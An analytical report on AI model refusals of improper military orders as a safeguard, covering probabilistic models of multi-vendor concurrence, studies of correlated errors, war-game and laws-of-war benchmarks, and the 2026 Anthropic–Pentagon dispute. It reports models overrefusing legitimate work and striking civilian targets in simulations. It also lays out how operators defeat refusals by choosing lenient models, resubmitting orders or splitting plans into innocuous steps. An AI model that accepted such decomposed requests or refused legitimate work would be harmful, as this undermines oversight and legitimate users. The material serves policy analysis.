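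Sah and Stiglitz found the same trade-off in their organisations. A polyarchy accepts more projects than a hierarchy, both good and bad. Which does better depends on the mix of projects and on how serious each kind of mistake is. For military orders, the answer depends on how common improper orders are and how much damage they do.

Suppose one order in a thousand is improper, and four independent models each refuse half of improper orders and wrongly refuse 2% of proper ones. Requiring all four to agree, instead of letting an official use any one that complies, stops another 87.5% of the improper orders but blocks another 7.8% of the proper ones. Because proper orders are so much more common, the requirement is worthwhile only if an average improper order does about 89 times as much harm as an average proper order does good. The requirement would be absurd for routine paperwork, but an order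 to fire on a crowd or arrest opposition leaders could easily do that much harm. The calculation also assumes that blocked orders are never carried out. If a person could quickly correct wrongful refusals, the required ratio of harm to good would be lower.

A government could also require only some of the models to agree. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analyses how much agreement a committee should require, given the costs of accepting bad projects and rejecting good ones. Requiring any three of the same four models to accept an order stops about 69% of improper orders and blocks only 0.2% of proper ones. Compared with requiring all four to accept, this stops about a quarter fewer improper orders but removes nearly all of the wrongful refusals.

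Requiring any two of the four models to accept an order stops only 31% of improper orders, fewer than a single model stops, because the operator can choose whichever two accept. Requiring a second opinion from a fixed second model would stop 75%. Whether a concurrence rule protects better than a single model depends on how many models must agree and who picks them.

The best-known result on group decisions comes from the French mathematician Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that if voters decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, with its chance of being right approaching certainty. Five models that each independently refuse an improper order 60% of the time would stop it 68% of the time by majority vote. But if each refuses only 40% of the time, the majority would stop it 32% of the time, less often than a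 single model would.

Average accuracy can mislead here too. *More, better or different?* (2024) describes a proof that, among three-member juries whose members are right 70% of the time on average, the best has two members who are always right and one who is right only 10% of the time. The two reliable members can always outvote the unreliable one, but under free choice the operator could ask only the unreliable one.

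Correlation between voters weakens Condorcet's guarantee. In the version Karge analyses, if voters are on average 30 percentage points more likely to choose the right answer than any wrong one, the guarantee holds only when the correlation is below about 0.05. Above that level, a majority may still do well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Operations that need several models

Some operations need several models to accept the order, even if no rule requires it. One vendor's model might be the only one with access to certain intelligence, another's might run the logistics software, and a third's might control the drones. If no other model can do a necessary step, a refusal at that step stops the operation. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the mirror image of the unilateralist's curse, because when everyone has to take part, any one participant can spoil the plan.

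Suppose an operation has four steps that each require a different model, and each model refuses half the time. The chance that refusals block the operation is 93.75%, the same as under full concurrence. If two models can do each step and the operator may use either, the chance falls to 68%. If any of the four models can do any step, it falls to 23%. These figures assume that the models make a fresh and independent decision at every step. That assumption favors the safeguard, because a model that has accepted the first step may be inclined to accept the rest.

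Adding vendors can therefore make an improper order harder to carry out if each vendor does a separate part of the work. This protection weakens as their products become interchangeable, and a buyer that fears depending on one vendor wants interchangeable products.

Dividing the work into routine-looking requests also makes each model less likely to refuse. If the refusal rate at each of the four steps falls to 10%, the chance of stopping the operation is 34%, even if no model can replace another. If all four models can do each step, the chance drops to about 0.04%. Using several vendors makes refusal even less likely when none of them receives enough of the plan to recognise it.

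### When a refusal only causes delay

A refusal that an operator can get around may still delay an order, which can matter if somebody else uses the time to object. During the 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, a few hours of hesitation were enough for the plotters to lose their support. An AI model's refusal could give a lawyer time to read the order, or a junior officer time to tell a superior or a member of Congress.

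If an operator tries four models in turn, each model refuses half the time, and each refusal gives someone else a 20% chance to stop the order before the next attempt, the order fails about 19% of the time. That is three times as often as when the operator can choose freely and nobody intervenes, but still far below the 50% failure rate with a single model. Even if someone stepped in after every refusal, the order would fail at most half the time, because the first model accepts it the other half and there is no refusal to act on.

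The engineering parallel is a standby system, in which a spare part switches on when the main one fails. NIST gives the example of a space probe whose computer has a 45% chance of lasting two years. Adding a second computer on standby raises the probe's chance of working that long to 81%. A standby AI model likewise improves an operator's chance of completing a task, though the delay depends on how long the switch takes.

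Switching to another model may take seconds if it is already on the same portal, leaving nobody time to object, but it may take months if the government has to bring a new vendor onto a classified network. A long delay could defeat an order that has to succeed in one night, such as an attack on a parliament, but it would do less against a surveillance programme meant to run for years. In either case, the delay helps only if someone other than the operator learns of the refusal and can act on it.

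### How operators and vendors adapt

The formulas don't account for what operators learn from earlier orders. In the example with one strict model and three lenient ones, an operator might try the strict model first and be refused. The next time, he would go straight to a model that had accepted a similar request. He would face no refusal or delay, and the strict model would have no record of the request. Under free choice, the chance of stopping him is close to zero for any kind of order he knows one model accepts, whatever the average refusal rates are.

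Because a model's answers can vary, sending it the same request four times is much like asking four different models once. Resubmitting an order can also defeat a concurrence rule. Four independent models that each refuse half the time will all accept an order on about 6% of attempts, but an operator who can resubmit the order 20 times has a 72% chance of getting it through. He could succeed faster if he could collect the acceptances one at a time. A model that refused the order every time would prevent this, so consistency can matter more than a high refusal rate on the first attempt.

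Refusal rates may also change as the number of vendors grows. A company that holds the only contract can refuse an order without losing the work to a rival, at least for a while. Once it has rivals, each refusal may cost it business, which gives it a reason to make its model more compliant. If so, an additional vendor could lower r for every model, and the protection under full concurrence would grow more slowly than the formulas predict or even shrink. For example, four models that each refuse 10% of the time stop an order only 34% of the time under full concurrence, less often than one model that refuses half the time.

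Under full concurrence, knowing which model is most lenient doesn't help the operator, because the strictest model still has to accept the order. He would have to learn which wording or omitted facts lead the strictest model to accept, and he could practise on that model unless someone limited his attempts or reviewed the refusals.

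## Do models from different companies judge differently?

Models from different companies differ in how much violence they recommend and how often they refuse, but they also tend to make the same mistakes. No published study appears to have given the same unlawful military orders to several vendors' models and recorded which orders each one refused, so nobody has measured how much their refusals overlap or what c is for such orders.

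The best related data cover factual errors, meaning wrong answers to questions that have a right one. A few studies compare moral or strategic judgments, such as which target to strike, and a few count refusals. A model can describe the law correctly and still help someone break it, or refuse a lawful request that it has interpreted correctly, so data on errors are only indirect evidence about refusals.

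### Shared mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. Counting all agreement would be misleading, because two good models agree on most questions simply by being right. The data were 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a Stanford project that publishes test results, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

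When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong answers would produce a match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random picking. Nearly every pair of models matched more often than chance would predict.

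Models matched more often if they had the same developer, the same architecture (the basic design of the network) or a similar size, or if both were accurate. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than developer. Two models from the same company matched about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. A government that buys the best model from each of several companies may therefore be buying the models whose mistakes overlap most. Errors in the answer key could explain part of the accuracy effect, though, because accurate models that give the right answer are all marked wrong when the key is wrong.

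Models from different companies can also be very similar. One of Google's older models and one from Writer, a smaller company, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

Shared mistakes make one model less reliable at checking another's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. It often overrated models from its own company the most. In work that Kim and colleagues discuss, Goel and others similarly found in 2025 that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that a model acting as judge favours models that resemble it. If a second vendor's model reviews a plan, it will probably miss some of the errors it would have made itself.

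Kim and colleagues also tested a task without a single right answer. They had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated employers who each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants independently, only 0.3% would have gotten none.

An applicant who needs only one employer to say yes is like an operator who needs only one AI model to comply. In the previous section's simple model of overlap, 20% of applicants would be rejected by every employer if c were about 0.26. A small part of the result arises because some employers drew the same AI model by chance, and rating résumés is very different from judging orders. Still, the experiment illustrates how similar judgments can lead every AI model to refuse some requests, however many models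 are available.

### How much agreement should we expect?

Whether models agree too much depends on how often independent models should agree. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that there is no neutral way to set this baseline. Their paper re-examines the study by Kim and colleagues, which Garg co-wrote.

Two students who have never met may choose the same wrong answer because it is tempting. The earlier study's baseline doesn't account for this, because it treats every wrong answer to a question as equally tempting. To correct for it, Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. They applied it to every answer option separately, so that the estimates reflect how tempting each wrong option is. Most of the excess agreement then disappeared, and some pairs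 of models agreed slightly less than expected.

This doesn't prove that the models are independent. The method has to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if they all share a blind spot, it may record the question as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models hardly seemed correlated, although they probably share much of their design and training. The correlation appeared once the analysis included other companies' models. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

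The paper leaves open whether the models in the Helm data share failures. It draws a firmer conclusion from the Hugging Face data, where models fall into two clusters. The clusters seem to reflect who built the models and which earlier models they were based on, rather than which subjects they are good at.

A disguised unlawful order that every vendor's model accepts will get past the check whether the models share a blind spot or the disguise is simply good, but the remedy depends on the cause. Training models differently might fix a shared blind spot. If the operator has left out the facts that make an order illegal, however, another vendor's model that receives the same request will probably accept it too, and the remedy is to give the models better information.

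The choice of baseline matters even more in a study of forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro measured each error as the model's probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and the other two pairs had correlations of 0.75 and 0.74. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like "a single oracle with noise", and cites a figure of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from earlier research.

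These models are several generations old, and some of the answers may have been in their training data. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models answered them correctly with near certainty. Leaving those questions out only raised the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78.

A bigger problem with the measure is that all three models' errors on a question are calculated from the same outcome, so the errors move together even if the forecasts are unrelated. If two forecasters who knew nothing picked probabilities at random, typically within 20 points of 50%, and half of the events happened, the correlation between their errors would be about 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the models reason alike, and using it as the value of c would be a mistake.

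In Spiro's data, all three models overestimated how likely events were, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. This is better evidence that the models are similar, and it means that asking a second vendor's model would not have corrected the first one's bias.

### Judgments about the use of force

War games show clearer differences between companies' models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model chose from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, but only because the simulation imitated accidents by sometimes replacing a player's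 choice with a more extreme one.

A model's behaviour also depended on the scenario. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained, seldom used nuclear weapons and lost every time. In games with a deadline, it used them in every one and won three-quarters. A buyer who had tested the models only without a deadline might have picked GPT-5.2 as a cautious second opinion, and would have badly misjudged how it would behave in a crisis with one.

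Eight of the options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender. No model chose any of them in more than 300 turns, even when it was losing. A government consulting all three models would have received different recommendations on how far to escalate, but no recommendation to concede. The models were playing assigned roles in a small number of games, and Payne was testing strategy, so the results don't show whether a model would refuse a real order.

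In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) looked more directly at the laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilian objects. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 directed military action in 90 simulated conflicts set in three regions. All three models attacked civilian targets, but Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with Gemini's 0.90. The models also tolerated more harm to civilians as a crisis went on.

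Drinkall concludes that choosing a model for military use means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. An operator who can choose freely can also use a fourfold difference between models to decide which vendor to ask.

### Refusing unlawful requests

*From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) is the closest thing to a test of how models respond to unlawful orders. It gave eight models from six companies 322 requests that openly break the customary laws of war, based on the 161 rules that the International Committee of the Red Cross has identified. One request was for ways to disguise combatants as civilians, and another was for the tactics that would best terrorise a population into submission. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused all of them, and Mistral Large refused the fewest, at 88.8%.

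Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered none of the 322 requests and Mistral Large answered 36, so an operator with access to both would have got 36 answers. An operator with access to all eight models would have got answers to between 36 and 106 requests (11% to 33%). The lower figure applies if the other models answered only requests that Mistral Large also answered, and the higher one if no two models answered the same request. Mavi and colleagues report a total for each model but not which requests the models had in common, so their study can't narrow this range.

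The requests were also easier to refuse than real orders would be. Each was a single question with an obvious illegal purpose. None claimed military authority or split the task into innocent-looking parts. More complex requests that used technical language or asked for code were more likely to get past the models' safeguards. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes the refusals as encouraging but fragile.

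Newer models have been tested on more realistic scenarios. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and places, and asked nine models for a tactical plan. The scenarios contain legal traps, such as human shields or military targets next to protected buildings. A model can usually comply by proposing a lawful plan, so most of the scenarios aren't unlawful orders, and refusing isn't necessarily the right response.

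| Company | Openly unlawful requests refused (Mavi and colleagues) | Combat scenarios refused (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 98.8% and 100% (two models) | 8.1% |
| OpenAI | 98.8% and 99.1% (two models) | 18.4% |
| Google | 95.0% | 10.3% |
| Alibaba | 93.5% | 2.9% |
| Meta | 93.2% | 5.1% |
| Mistral | 88.8% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | not tested | 4.4% |

For Alibaba and Meta, the last column gives the result for the larger of two models. Neither study tested xAI's Grok.

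Anthropic's models refused about as many openly unlawful requests as OpenAI's, but Anthropic's newer model refused fewer than half as many combat scenarios. Models that refused more often did not show better legal judgment. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused more scenarios than Claude Opus 4.6, but its plans stayed within the legal limits 85% of the time, compared with 92% for Claude's.

Three models produced those legal scores, using checklists written by military lawyers. Two of the three, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, also took the top two places. If models give higher scores to answers like their own, this could have helped both of them. Li and colleagues date their tests to January and February 2026, but OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March, so the dates or the model's name may be wrong.

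*WARBENCH* contains one piece of evidence that refusals overlap. The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all refused scenarios drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet region, which were just as violent. If the three companies' models refused independently at the rates in the table, all three would refuse the same scenario only about once in 650. But political sensitivity, rather than a breach of the law, seems to have triggered the shared refusals. Such refusals could block a lawful operation in one region without stopping an unlawful one in another.

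Refusal rates vary so much with the questions that no single figure describes a vendor. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) asked 20 models 519 questions about US military doctrine. The models answered 81% to 95% correctly, and none refused more than 1.7%, although the refusals tended to concern serious matters such as when troops may open fire or how to treat detainees. These questions test a model's knowledge of the rules, which it would need to recognise an unlawful order, but not whether it would refuse one. By contrast, *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) found refusal rates as high as 98.2% among 34 models given legitimate military questions.

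In *Self and Cross-Model Distillation for LLMs* (2024), models from several developers all refused most requests about illegal activities. They differed much more over requests for confidential information, which Meta's Llama 3 models refused far less often than Claude 3 or GPT-3.5. This fits the expectation that vendors' models will agree about obvious crimes and disagree about less clear cases. However, the models are now very old, and the requests were civilian.

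### Why separately built models resemble each other

Engineers have known for decades that programs developed separately can still fail on the same inputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Most versions were highly reliable, but in a million tests they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. The AI-written programs that Ron and colleagues tested failed together in much the same way.

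AI vendors have more in common than those students did, because they train their models on much of the same material from the public internet. Spiro suggests that models from different companies make similar errors because of this overlap, and because they use the same general type of network (the transformer) and go through similar training on human feedback. In that training, people rate a model's answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Spiro doesn't test these causes. Kim and colleagues' results support architecture as one cause, but it can't be the only one, because accurate models made similar mistakes even when their architectures differed.

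In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) compared human readers' reviews of 742 books with reviews by models from several developers. The readers' average verdicts ranged from very bad to very good, but those from a version of Llama 2 trained for conversation were nearly all positive. Other models' verdicts were also less varied and more positive than the readers'. Wu and colleagues think the main cause is probably the training that uses human feedback to make models helpful and acceptable to users. Giving the models different personas or making their output more random did not solve the problem.

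Such training could help or harm refusals. If raters at every company dislike answers that help with murder, every company's model will learn to refuse such requests, and rerouting the request will fail. But if raters rarely see subtly unlawful military orders, every model may fail to recognize them. Buyers can also make models more alike by writing the same demands into every vendor's contract.

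Models can also become alike because developers train them on one another's answers, which is called distillation. The new model may then copy the older one's refusals and blind spots along with its skills. Vicuna, for example, is a version of Meta's Llama that researchers trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT. In the 2024 comparison of refusals, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 were among the models that most often refused requests for confidential information, while Meta's Llama 3 models answered much more often. This is only suggestive, because Vicuna was built on an earlier version of Llama. Developers can also copy other models by accident, when AI-written text on the web ends up in their training data.

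Training could in principle make joint failures rarer. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies whether someone with a single dataset can train several accurate models that seldom all fail on the same case, and finds that this depends on why a model fails. Some failures come from random choices made during training. For these, retraining on the same data with a suitable method can produce a model that gets the case right, and the chance that every model fails falls exponentially with the number of models.

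Other failures happen because the data lack the right examples, and training more models on the same data won't fix those. If a dataset is large enough to contain, on average, one example of a rare kind of case, there is about a 37% chance that it contains none. Every model trained on it may then get such cases wrong. Reducing that chance to 0.1% takes nearly seven times as much data.

Cohen and colleagues prove their results for simple yes-or-no classifiers, not language models. But the problem of missing examples probably applies to military orders too, since public text contains few realistic examples of disguised unlawful orders. If all the vendors trained on one shared collection of such orders, each model might refuse more of them, but they would all tend to miss whatever the collection left out. Vendors who each wrote examples with their own lawyers and former officers would be less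 likely to have the same gaps.

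## What happened when one vendor refused the Pentagon's terms?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to sign a contract that would have let the Pentagon use Claude for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon dropped the company and declared it a supply chain risk, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. The fullest public account is the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which quotes the two sides' private emails. The judge ruled for Anthropic, but she relied mostly on facts the government did not dispute.

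### Two limits the Pentagon had accepted

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had access to Claude Gov, a version for national security work with a looser usage policy than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 that policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon didn't treat those limits as a danger at the time, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

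The limits were only a contractual promise. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not see the Pentagon's requests, change the model or shut it down. A monitor in Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but it could not block anything and Anthropic could not read the scores. If an officer had used Claude to track large numbers of Americans, the model's training might have led it to refuse. If it had not refused, Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told the company.

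The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every vendor, instructing in a memorandum that any Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. He also promised "hard-nosed realism" about responsible AI in place of "utopian idealism". xAI, Google and OpenAI accepted the clause for at least some of their work while Anthropic was still negotiating.

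### What each side said it wanted

Dario Amodei, for Anthropic, and Emil Michael, for the Pentagon, exchanged emails and draft contract language from early December to early March. Amodei wrote that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. In an email of 15 January, he said Anthropic based its limits on what it knew about how its models fail, and was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

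Anthropic had moral reasons too. It told the court that dropping the two limits would contradict its founding purpose. It also opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The technical objection to autonomous weapons could lapse as models improve, but the objection to surveillance would probably grow stronger because more capable models would be better at surveillance.

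Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic was trying to give itself a veto over operations by adding limits beyond those in the law. As evidence, he later described a meeting on 4 December at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive's conversation with a Pentagon software supplier, in which the executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

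The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation, and the government did not explain in its papers what had worried the executive. The December meeting is better evidence for the Pentagon. Anthropic may have meant the exception as a concession, but if the vendor can lift a limit by telephone, a company employee would have to decide during an operation whether to lift it.

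The Pentagon has also said that it does not intend to use Claude for either of the two purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, accepting Anthropic's limits would have changed little about how it used Claude, at least for the time being. The Pentagon was defending its right to decide how to use Claude, and Anthropic wanted a promise that would hold even if the officials in charge changed their plans or left. Unlike a statement of intent, a contract term would have bound their successors for as long as the contract ran.

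### The ultimatum and the break

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military, the military's partners and other agencies. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. The threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

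Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he said the company "cannot in good conscience" give the access the Pentagon wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors, suppliers and partners to end all commercial activity with Anthropic.

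OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon hours after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic. OpenAI says the agreement has its own limits, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told his staff in a memo that the protections OpenAI and the Pentagon described were "safety theater".

Civilian agencies responded quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible. By the following Monday, the health department was telling its staff to look for alternatives.

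Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close". They never reached a deal, and on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Michael's email makes the dispute look less like a clash of fixed principles than the public statements do, although before sending it he had already written that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat to national security.

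### Why one company had two court cases

Hegseth relied on two laws. The older is section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code. According to Lawfare, Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service had broken into classified Pentagon networks with malware on a USB drive. The section defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it.

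The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition has the same words about sabotage and malicious functions as the older law, but it covers any person, adds the extraction of data, and ends with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". The two courts' rulings on the designations depended largely on this difference. A company can challenge an exclusion under the 2018 law only in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed one case there and another in California on 9 March.

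On 26 March the California judge, Rita Lin, suspended the measures before her, including one of the two designations. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to other vendors. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, made under the 2018 law, so it stayed in force. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought a "relatively contained" financial loss to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during a war.

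### The ruling for Anthropic

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She set aside the designation under section 3252 and held that the government had punished Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects. The government's lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. Lin disagreed, because the two limits had been in place for two years without complaint about supply chain risk, and Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute reached the press. Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among its reasons.

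Lin also held that section 3252 deals with covert sabotage, so it does not cover a company that openly insists on its contract terms. The law requires the Pentagon to consider less intrusive measures first, and she found no sign that it had. Under the Pentagon's rules, the risk assessment should have come from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

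The government's case was also technically weak. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no way to do this, and the government dropped the claim, arguing instead that the company might hide a flaw in a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every new version, and that the Pentagon decides whether to install it. The government also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, which left only its claim that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

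In the ruling, Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional authority, and she repeated that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes. Government lawyers had conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all commercial dealings with the company. The ruling still protects a vendor that refuses terms and criticises the government from punishment of this kind.

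### The ruling for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, with Trump appointees Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao in the majority. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) had reported in May that both judges questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all. They did review his decision, but they asked only whether it was reasonable and gave the Pentagon extra latitude because the case concerned national security.

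The majority held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. The judges took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association for technology companies that supported Anthropic in court. On this reading, a company can be a supply chain risk because of "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

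The judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" and did not dispute Lin's conclusions about the older law. According to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report, they found that Anthropic, by its own admission, builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from performing certain tasks. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse national security work that the Pentagon considered necessary and within its contract. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that over-restricted models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

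Anthropic could not reach a model already on the Pentagon's systems, but this did not matter to the majority. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that the judges found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The judges also relied on two pieces of evidence about refusals. The law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), lists them as Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a potential Pentagon operation would violate its terms of use.

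Both items look weaker when compared with the California record. The refusals in that record happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and no document shows that the agency was unhappy with the result. The second item seems to be the executive's remark that Amodei had disowned, though the two courts had different records. Neither item shows that Claude Gov refused a military task. But the majority asked only whether Hegseth's fear was reasonable, and a model that has blocked legitimate work at one agency might do so at another.

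Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, whom President George H. W. Bush had nominated, dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception, so she thought it required the same kind of hostile intent as the older law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon thinks unreasonable is certain to count as manipulating its product.

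Henderson's warning also applies to other vendors. Every vendor trains its models, and nearly all train in some refusals. OpenAI's safety systems, if they work as the company says, give it more power to stop a request than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov. If that power is what makes a vendor a risk, the argument applies more strongly to OpenAI. Hegseth has not designated OpenAI, and the law leaves that choice to him. But a vendor will hesitate to use its safeguards against the Pentagon's wishes if they are legally safe only while the Pentagon finds them reasonable.

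The two courts also disagreed about the facts behind the free-speech claim. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions, while the D.C. Circuit saw "no causal connection" and attributed the actions to the failed contract talks. The appeals court also accepted that urgency justified giving Anthropic no hearing before the designation, because the war with Iran began within days of the break.

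On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Such petitions rarely succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one may have a better chance because of the dissent, the novelty of the questions and the conflict with the California ruling. Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon had not yet posted the formal exclusion order in the federal contractor database, which it must do before it can apply the exclusion broadly.

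### What the dispute can and cannot show

The dispute was about contract terms. Nobody has reported that Anthropic or Claude blocked a military order, or that the Pentagon asked Claude to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or run an autonomous weapon. The case therefore provides no evidence about whether Claude would have refused such requests. It also does not help estimate how often any vendor's model would refuse an improper order, or how often models from different vendors would refuse the same one.

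The only documented model refusals in this case occurred at the public health agency, where the model refused legitimate work. The refusals ended when the vendor changed what the agency could do with the model. That was the right outcome for the agency, but it also illustrates that a model's refusals last only as long as its vendor supports them.

The case does test whether one vendor's refusal can constrain a buyer that has other vendors. In the free-choice calculation, an order fails only if everyone refuses. By the end of February, Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's terms, but its three main rivals had accepted them in some form. Anthropic's refusal, however firm, therefore could not keep the Pentagon from buying a frontier model under an "any lawful use" clause.

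If all four companies had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have faced a harder choice. It could have accepted the limits, relied on open-weight models, or used the Defense Production Act to compel a company to supply it, which would probably have led to another court case.

### Did the rivals make the refusal pointless?

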